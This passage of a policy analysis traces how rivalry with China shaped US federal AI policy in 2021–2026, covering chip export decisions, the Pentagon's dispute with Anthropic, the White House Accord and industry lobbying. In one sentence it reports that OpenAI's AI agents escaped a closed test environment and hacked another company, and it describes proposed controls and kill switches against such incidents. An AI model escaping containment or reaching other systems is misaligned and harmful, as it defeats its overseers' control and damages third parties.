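*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay by a freelance journalist, calls the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". The recommendation defines AGI but does not estimate how close China is to building it, which is a serious gap if Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are mainly pursuing something else. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. That gave him a possible interest in a contract-based programme,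 but it does not explain the votes of the other 11 commissioners. Congress did not create the programme in the following year.

### Revocation, Stargate and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a general cancellation of Biden's measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in which he credited American success to "the strength of our free markets", research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and did not name China or any other rival. He told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or change anything that obstructed American dominance.

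The timing suggests that fear of DeepSeek did not cause Trump to revoke Biden's order. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, and the panic on the American stock market came a week later. The Republican Party had already promised to revoke the order in its July 2024 platform, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A longer-standing fear of China may have contributed to that promise, but so did a general dislike of regulation and of Biden's social policies.

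The day after the revocation, Trump announced Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of data centres, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. He called China a competitor and promised to use emergency powers to help supply electricity. Private investors were to provide the money, and builders had started work on the first site, in Texas, in 2024. The announcement therefore shows how Trump wanted to present private investment, but it is weak evidence that fear of China led to the project.

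The White House set out its full programme in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race". In his opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative because "our global competitors" are racing to use the same technologies. His officials, quoted in Asia Times, promised more than 90 federal actions and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. They compared the race with the space race, in which a federal agency led the American effort. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan as a bid for supremacy in a race with China.

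Officials already favoured fewer rules when they asked the public for ideas, a request that drew more than 10,000 comments. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports that they said they wanted to make sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation".

Even so, the plan gave the government some new roles. Officials proposed testing leading models for national security risks, tightening enforcement of export controls, and arranging for the military to have priority access to private computing power in an emergency. These parts fit the state account better than the company account, though most of the plan was about helping companies build and sell AI.

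### Federal pre-emption of state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. This federal pre-emption, or overriding, of state laws would have left developers with very few binding AI rules, because Congress had passed no general AI law to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband money and argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race.

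On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after withdrawing from a compromise with Cruz that she thought left children and artists unprotected. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But senators who agreed with him about China still put other concerns first. Republican governors had also objected to losing their states' powers.

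Trump addressed AI regulation again in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order states that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming them, and that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. It then makes three complaints against state laws, none of which depends on the United States having a foreign rival: 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, some laws put ideological bias into models, and some apply beyond state borders.

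An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump used indirect methods. He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws within 90 days. States with laws on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place states' rules for their own use of AI and state laws on child safety, which had been among Blackburn's main concerns.

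Pre-empting state AI laws would free companies from those laws and give the federal government more control over AI policy. Trump wanted the national standard to be "minimally burdensome", but a later Congress could make it stricter, and states would then have less power to set different rules.

### Intel and the Genesis Mission

The same administration expanded the government's role in chips and science. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which its supporters had promoted partly as an answer to China, offered grants to companies that built chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to agree not to expand advanced chip-making in China for ten years. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of grants and other federal awards to Intel into a 9.9% government stake in the company.

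Trump and his officials justified the government's stake in Intel mainly by the need to make advanced chips in the United States and to give taxpayers a return. China had come up earlier that month, when Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its shares gave it little formal control. Trump's public attack on Tan probably influenced the company more than the shares did.

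In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data so that AI can speed up research. He wrote, without naming China, that the country was in a race for global technology dominance, and he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. The mission is narrower than the project the China commission had proposed a year earlier, because it applies AI to science and does not aim to build AGI. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the government runs the programme but relies on the companies for much of the technology.

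### Comparing the stated reasons

| Date | Measure or proposal | China as a stated reason | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Named | Larger public role through research money |
| October 2022 | Chip export controls | Named throughout | More government control over chip sales |
| October 2023 | Order 14110 | Not given as the reason for the reporting duty | More government access to information |
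| October 2024 | National security memorandum | "Strategic competitors" | Support for companies and voluntary testing |
| November 2024 | "Manhattan Project-like" programme | Named in the report | Government direction through private contracts |
| January 2025 | Revocation and order 14179 | No rival named | More freedom for companies |
| January 2025 | Stargate | Named by Trump | Companies build and own |
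| July 2025 | Senate vote on the moratorium | Used by the losing side | States keep their powers |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "Global competitors" in Trump's opening | Mostly more freedom for companies |
| August 2025 | Stake in Intel | Secondary to domestic chip-making | Government ownership, little formal control |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | A race, no rival named | Federal programme with company partners |
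| December 2025 | Order 14365 | "Adversaries" | Less state control, more federal control |

The measures that most clearly name China do not favour private control. The 2021 commissioners wanted public money, the export officials took control of chip sales, and the 2024 commissioners wanted the government to direct a national programme. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's order without mentioning a rival. Both presidents aimed for American leadership, but Biden added a reporting duty and Trump removed it. The change of president explains that reversal better than any change in the Chinese threat.

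However, the two commissions only gave advice, and Congress mostly ignored their most expensive proposals. Under both presidents, the measures on AI models that took effect left ownership with companies. This fits the company account, but it also fits Biden's simpler explanation that companies already had the engineers and the computers.

These documents give officials' stated reasons, which may not be their actual ones. In 2022 export officials wrote mostly about weapons and the Chinese military. According to CSIS, some American allies found this an incomplete explanation for such a sharp change in trade policy, and the 2024 memorandum later revealed a larger reason, the strategic importance of the most advanced AI. That memorandum never names China, but a senior official used China as an example when briefing reporters on it, according to AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on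 AI* (2024), so the omission of China from a document is also weak evidence of officials' motives. A decision that seems to help China is a better test of those motives than another statement about the race.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The decision to sell China better chips is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that fear of China drives policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, which in effect stopped sales and cost the company about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25%, but not sales of Nvidia's newest and most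 powerful chips.

Officials presented the chip sales as a way to beat China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that Nvidia would not sell them its best products. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to improve its chips. Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Trump said the H200 sales would support American jobs and bring in income for taxpayers.

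Critics replied that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. In July 2025 a group of 20 security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the H20 decision a strategic misstep. They pointed out that the H20 is very good at running finished models, though it is weaker at training new ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The institute expects a 16-fold advantage in computing power to give the United States a 13-month lead. If each doubling contributes equally to that lead, sales that doubled Chinese developers' computing power would shorten it by a little over three months.

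The military concern of 2022 also remained. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. In 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send Nvidia chips to China, which he denies. A White House official accused Moonshot of using such chips remotely through Thailand. Buyers who pay smugglers and risk losing their shipments evidently cannot get enough chips by other means. This weakens the argument supporters of sales can make, that a ban buyers can evade gives up revenue for little security.

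Sacks's argument about how to compete is coherent, and a sincere opponent of China could hold it, but it does not explain why the government takes a share of the revenue. A 25% charge makes American chips more expensive for Chinese buyers or less profitable for Nvidia, and either effect works against the aim of keeping China dependent on those chips. The share makes more sense if the administration also wanted money and a trade bargain. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying both chips, so the sales have created less dependence than Lutnick hoped.

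Fear of China probably limited which chips the administration would let China buy, since Trump held back the best ones. Within that limit, commercial and diplomatic aims seem to have decided whether it allowed H20 sales. The administration used competition with China to justify both stopping those sales in April and allowing them in July, so competition alone cannot explain the reversal.

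## Federal decisions in 2026

In 2026 the dangers of frontier models became much harder for officials to ignore. In July, OpenAI discovered that a group of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company. In September, the heads of three frontier developers called for joint work on pacing. China remained a close rival all year. The company account implies that fear of China would keep officials from answering these dangers with binding rules, while the state account implies that the dangers and the rivalry together would lead them to take more control.

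Federal officials asked more of AI companies in 2026 than in 2025, but mostly through voluntary agreements. The main exception was the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, which arose from a contract and came before the summer's incidents.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in November 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials apparently had no objection at first. According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, they gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating wider use of Claude, they asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all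 but the two uses its terms already prohibited.

Hegseth then made the demand a rule for all suppliers. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He called military AI a race, wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. He referred to "adversaries" without naming China. He also preferred competition to central planning and wanted to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI. He thus used the race to argue that companies should build the models but have no say in how the military used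 them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Although he refused the clause, Amodei also appealed to rivalry with China, writing that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

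Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military six months to replace it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Both men complained that a company was trying to dictate to the armed forces, but neither cited a law or mentioned China. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

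The formal designation was much narrower than the announcements. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation affected customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Government lawyers later told a court much the same. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
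|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September |

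In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation and Trump's order to agencies, and in August she ruled fully for Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but she thought the measures went so far beyond this that they looked like punishment for criticising the government in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In August she found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that her March order had limited practical effect at the Pentagon, whose technology chief insisted that the ban still stood.

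The ban under the 2018 law stayed in force because the Washington court refused to suspend it. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, explains that the judges weighed a mainly financial harm to Anthropic against military purchasing during an active conflict. In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to decline certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the free-speech claim. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety and had acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions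 it dislikes.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the decision does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The decision also may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

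In the later stages of the case, the government's critics made the clearest argument about competition with China. Seventeen former security officials, including Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

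The episode shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer without owning it, and the limits of that pressure. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the appeals judges noted that investors had reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion since the exclusion. The Pentagon failed the stricter test of soft nationalisation, which is whether government can stop or change a model against its developer's wishes. The same designation could ruin a smaller company that depends on military contracts.

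### The June order on testing before release

Trump planned to sign a draft of his executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the reversal to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Trump himself cited America's lead, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

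Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order in private on 2 June. Earlier drafts had given the government access to models for 90 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final text cut this to 30. The Next Web describes the earlier testing as mandatory. If that is right, making the review voluntary weakened the order much more than shortening it did, because a developer can decline a voluntary review of any length.

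The final text, Executive Order 14409, is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening lines Trump credits the country's success to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. The review he asked officials to design works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
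2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

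The tests cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of human control, which Biden's reporting requirement had covered. Trump also told officials to create a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and the government could coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. In the White House text, he mentions global AI dominance and theft by "adversaries", but not China.

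The order rejects compulsory licensing, which limits what officials can do under it, but Congress could still require a licence, and a later president could issue a different order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the order, though voluntary, sets up a substantial system for testing and review, since the NSA's benchmarks and a government-run review period would exist whether or not developers had to use them. A later administration that wanted compulsory testing would have much less to set up.

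Outsiders had trouble judging how the review worked. Officials had until about 1 August to design it, but in September a coalition was still asking them to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework while writing their own rules.

The two versions of the order show the separate effects of danger and rivalry more clearly than most federal decisions do. The order's subject, and its timing a few months after Anthropic announced Mythos, suggest that worry about hacking led officials to want a review. Concern about the US lead over China then made the review shorter. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, also attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. This is good evidence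 for the company account, although Sacks had long favoured light regulation and would probably have opposed the draft anyway.

### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed around the start of June that the public take a 50% stake in leading AI companies. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of a "partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these remarks as an endorsement of Sanders's reasoning by a president who had championed deregulation until then. Sacks objected to government stakes.

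The political pressure that Lichtenberg describes was domestic. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, was attacking AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. Republican strategists saw in polls that Trump's own voters were uneasy. Republican members of Congress had tried to restrain the industry over jobs and child safety, and the White House had rebuffed them each time. Giving the public a share of AI companies' profits would have addressed some of this anger without creating a new regulator. These reasons for a public share do not depend on China, and they resemble Altman's reason for discussing a government stake in OpenAI.

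The proposals also differed greatly in how much control they would give the government. If the shares carried ordinary votes, a 50% stake would let the government block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders. A small stake on the terms of the Intel deal would mainly bring in money. The agreement Trump signed in September with Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies covered safety controls and transferred no shares. He returned to the idea of a government stake in November with his remark about buying into Nvidia.

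### Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for cooperation on pacing. Trump responded on social media on 14 September with the strongest statement of the China argument. He called the danger of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. He added that only China was happy about a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

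Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and cited his treatment of Amodei as an example. His position was closer to personal control by the president than to the free market his officials had praised in 2025. Companies can plan for a published rule much more easily than for the chance that the president will turn against them.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying that China would overtake the United States. He also wanted to make sure that models were safe, and said the country had to do this while staying ahead. His argument against a moratorium does not by itself rule out testing or a duty to report incidents, unless these would slow American companies enough for China to pass them.

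Sacks, an influential opponent of new rules, rejected the companies' appeal without mentioning China. He wrote that developers who found their unreleased models frightening could slow down without anyone's permission. He did not address the companies' main difficulty, that a developer who slows down alone loses ground to the others. He accused them of wanting a cartel exempt from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate against customers' interests, and suspected that they also feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks. Other allies of Trump dismissed the warnings as left-wing politics.

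The Los Angeles Times reported that China's progress had "pushed Trump to let U.S. industry move ahead with few constraints". This is the company account's claim, and the posts support it only as far as they reveal Trump's motives. Trump had revoked Biden's order before DeepSeek alarmed Washington, so in September he was defending a policy he already held.

Later that month his administration also began to treat China as a partner in managing the risk. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had called for urgent talks on safety guardrails and testing. Axios reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping. The agreement does not restrict either country, but it makes it harder to argue that any discussion of common limits would only help Beijing.

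### The White House Accord

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement about it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia joined him on 29 September in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by a law firm, lists its four layers of control:

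1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

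The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. The others are modeled on financial auditing at large companies, where an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to catch what managers miss or hide. The law requires financial audits and punishes fraud, but under the Accord a company hires its own auditor, and neither the auditor nor the government can stop a release.

Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" for Congress to make the steps compulsory. Crowell & Moring compare the Accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. Two administrations with opposite views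 on regulation began with the same method, which suggests that convenience matters as well as any fear of China, since a president can arrange a voluntary agreement in weeks without Congress.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which relates to Sacks's earlier warning. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing, and Crowell & Moring thinks the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. In a separate order that day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. The change is mostly cosmetic, but he also asked for a draft legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopts a definition, it could change the reach of existing laws.

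### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) and Crowell & Moring. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three deputies include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Sacks takes part from outside government.

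The members have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times, the charter tells them to consider whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. This would restore some of the reporting requirements Trump removed when he revoked Biden's order, but developers would report incidents after they happened instead of training plans and test results. The members must also examine the possible harm from excessive regulation. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve approach risk management. Unlike the Force, both agencies have binding powers over the firms they supervise. Lori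 Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, criticised the Force for having no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

On 3 December members of the Force met the companies and agreed on dates for putting the Accord into practice. CNA (2026) gives them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
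| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models do not enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but the administration announced no penalty for breaking one. The companies also have only until the end of the year to find auditors for work that few people have done. Because the standards aren't due until January, after the hiring deadline, a company could hire an auditor long before anyone has agreed what a good audit would examine.

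### Bills in Congress and the Democrats' plans

The administration's main request to Congress was for a national policy that would limit state laws. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary by the AI policy database AGORA, describes a proposal to pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body. The administration also asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and prevent censorship. Meanwhile, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In June, members of both parties circulated a draft that would temporarily pre-empt some state laws and, unlike the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, create federal rules.

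Interest in binding rules rose quickly in September, after a researcher who was leaving Anthropic warned that AI companies were building systems they could not control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers with proposals. They differ mainly in how much power they would give the government:

- Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers.
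- The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, stronger corporate governance and evaluation by third parties, which would turn much of the Accord into law.
- Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" to shut down AI agents in an emergency.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation.
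- Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most intelligent people.

The federal kill switch would meet the stricter test of soft nationalisation because officials could stop a system against its developer's wishes. Companies would still own their models under every proposal in the list.

In 2025, Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. In September 2026, although China had not become a weaker rival, he called the new dangers "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill. This suggests that he saw competition with China as a reason to oppose state laws, but not as a decisive reason to oppose federal testing. He remained suspicious of the people raising the alarm, and shared posts in which people asked whether the departing researcher had coordinated with groups that give money to liberal causes.

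Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. Members disagreed about what to limit and had little time before the midterm elections. Democrats won control of Congress in those elections, and from January they can choose which bills get hearings and votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports among the leading ideas. But lawmakers still disagree about pre-empting state laws, and overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of both houses.

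Democrats have started to cite China as a reason for regulation. On 3 December senators questioned Jensen Huang about whether more powerful chips could have reached China. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that Congress had to regulate the industry instead of trusting its leaders. A few months earlier, Johnson had cited China as a reason for restraint in regulating.

### Reasons given for the decisions of 2026

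The table continues the comparison of earlier federal measures. It adds a column for what seems to have prompted each decision, because officials often mention the race in documents about other subjects.

| Date | Measure or proposal | China as a stated reason | What prompted it | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hegseth's AI strategy | "Adversaries" | Military competition | More Pentagon control over terms of use |
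| February and March | Ban on Anthropic | Not given | Contract dispute | Heavy government pressure, with courts divided |
| May | Trump rejects the first draft order | The American lead | Fear of losing the lead | Less government access to models |
| June | Order 14409 | "Adversaries", as a theft risk | Hacking abilities of new models | Voluntary review, no licensing |
| June | Trump's "partnership" remark | Not given | Jobs and a share of the profits | Possible public stakes |
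| 14 September | Rejection of a slowdown | Named | Companies' calls for pacing | Companies keep control of the pace |
| 29 September | White House Accord | None among the four layers | Safety incidents | Companies check themselves |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Leading the world | Safety incidents | Advice, perhaps leading to mandatory reports |
| September to December | Bills on testing and kill switches | Used mostly by opponents | Safety incidents | More government control if passed |

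When Trump and Johnson directly cited China or the US lead in AI in decisions about models, their aim was to limit demands on companies. From 2021 to 2025, the measures that most clearly named China had instead given the government a larger role. This changed largely because the earlier measures dealt with research funding and with chips that Chinese buyers wanted, while the 2026 disputes were about whether American companies could release their own models quickly. An official who fears China can consistently support tight control over sales to China while wanting little control over what Americans build.

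The decision in May is stronger evidence of this than the posts in September. In May, Trump was hours from signing an order with a longer review and gave the American lead over China as his reason for stopping, whereas in September he refused something he had never supported. The lead can hardly have changed in the fifteen days before the Accord, so the Accord suggests that safety incidents and the political reaction to them could also move him a little. He went only as far as voluntary measures, which is what one would expect from both his concern about the lead and his general dislike of regulation.

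The dispute with Anthropic is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that beating China came first. Hegseth wanted the best models in service within weeks of their release, but he excluded a company whose model he had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". According to Amodei, the two restrictions had not been a barrier to the military's use of Claude. Hegseth could reply that he had other suppliers, and that a company able to block functions in wartime is itself a danger. The appeals judges accepted a version of the second argument. But if the Pentagon still wants Mythos, as the former officials told the court, then Hegseth was willing to give up some speed in the race with China in order to establish that the government, not the developer, decides how the military uses a model.

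## Lobbying, political speech and opinion surveys

If people mainly use fear of China to support positions they already hold, groups with opposing goals should make the same argument, and each should drop it when it stops helping. Opposing groups have made the same argument in recent lobbying. Cases where someone keeps making it even when it hurts their interests, or gives it up, are rarer but are better evidence of what people believe.

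### OpenAI's requests in March 2025

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI used China to support almost everything it wanted. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek's R1 showed the American lead was narrowing. Lehane (2025) made five groups of requests:

- **State laws.** Developers that joined a "purely voluntary" federal testing programme would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane cited 781 state AI bills introduced that year and argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.
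- **Copyright.** The government would protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Without it, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over", because Chinese developers would use the same works anyway.
- **Export controls.** Strict controls on China would stay, but friendly countries could buy as much American computing power as they liked.
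- **Infrastructure.** The government would support data centres with loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees. It would also use Title I of the Defense Production Act to put their turbines and transformers ahead of other customers' orders.
- **Government use.** Agencies would approve AI tools faster and pay for models trained on classified data.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document. Some of the requests depend much more than others on competition with China. Any company would like to avoid 50 sets of state rules, and faster approval would help agencies even if no other country made AI. The copyright request depends more on competition, since a rival that can use data forbidden to American companies has an advantage. But publishers were already suing OpenAI over its training data, so the company had a strong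 reason to want this protection regardless of China.

Lehane's requests also do not amount to a case for small government. He wanted testing to be voluntary for developers, but he also wanted public money and compulsory priority for their equipment orders. These requests fit the company account, but they would also make sense for a company that simply wanted to grow.

Many other organisations answered the White House, and Just Security compares replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, think tanks and trade groups. All three firms supported American leadership but disagreed about what it required. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and for government testing of models for national security risks. Google, which rents out computing power abroad, worried that export controls would burden American cloud companies.

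### The same argument for opposite policies

Transformer traces the argument back well before ChatGPT. The examples below all come from its article.

| Who | What they wanted | How they used China |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI | Told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | Said restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese ones |
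| Scale AI, a military contractor | More Pentagon spending on AI | Said China was spending three times as much as the United States |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Defeat of a California safety bill | Paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Warned that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first |
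| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Said America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

Each request would have helped the business of the company that made it. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need them. One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

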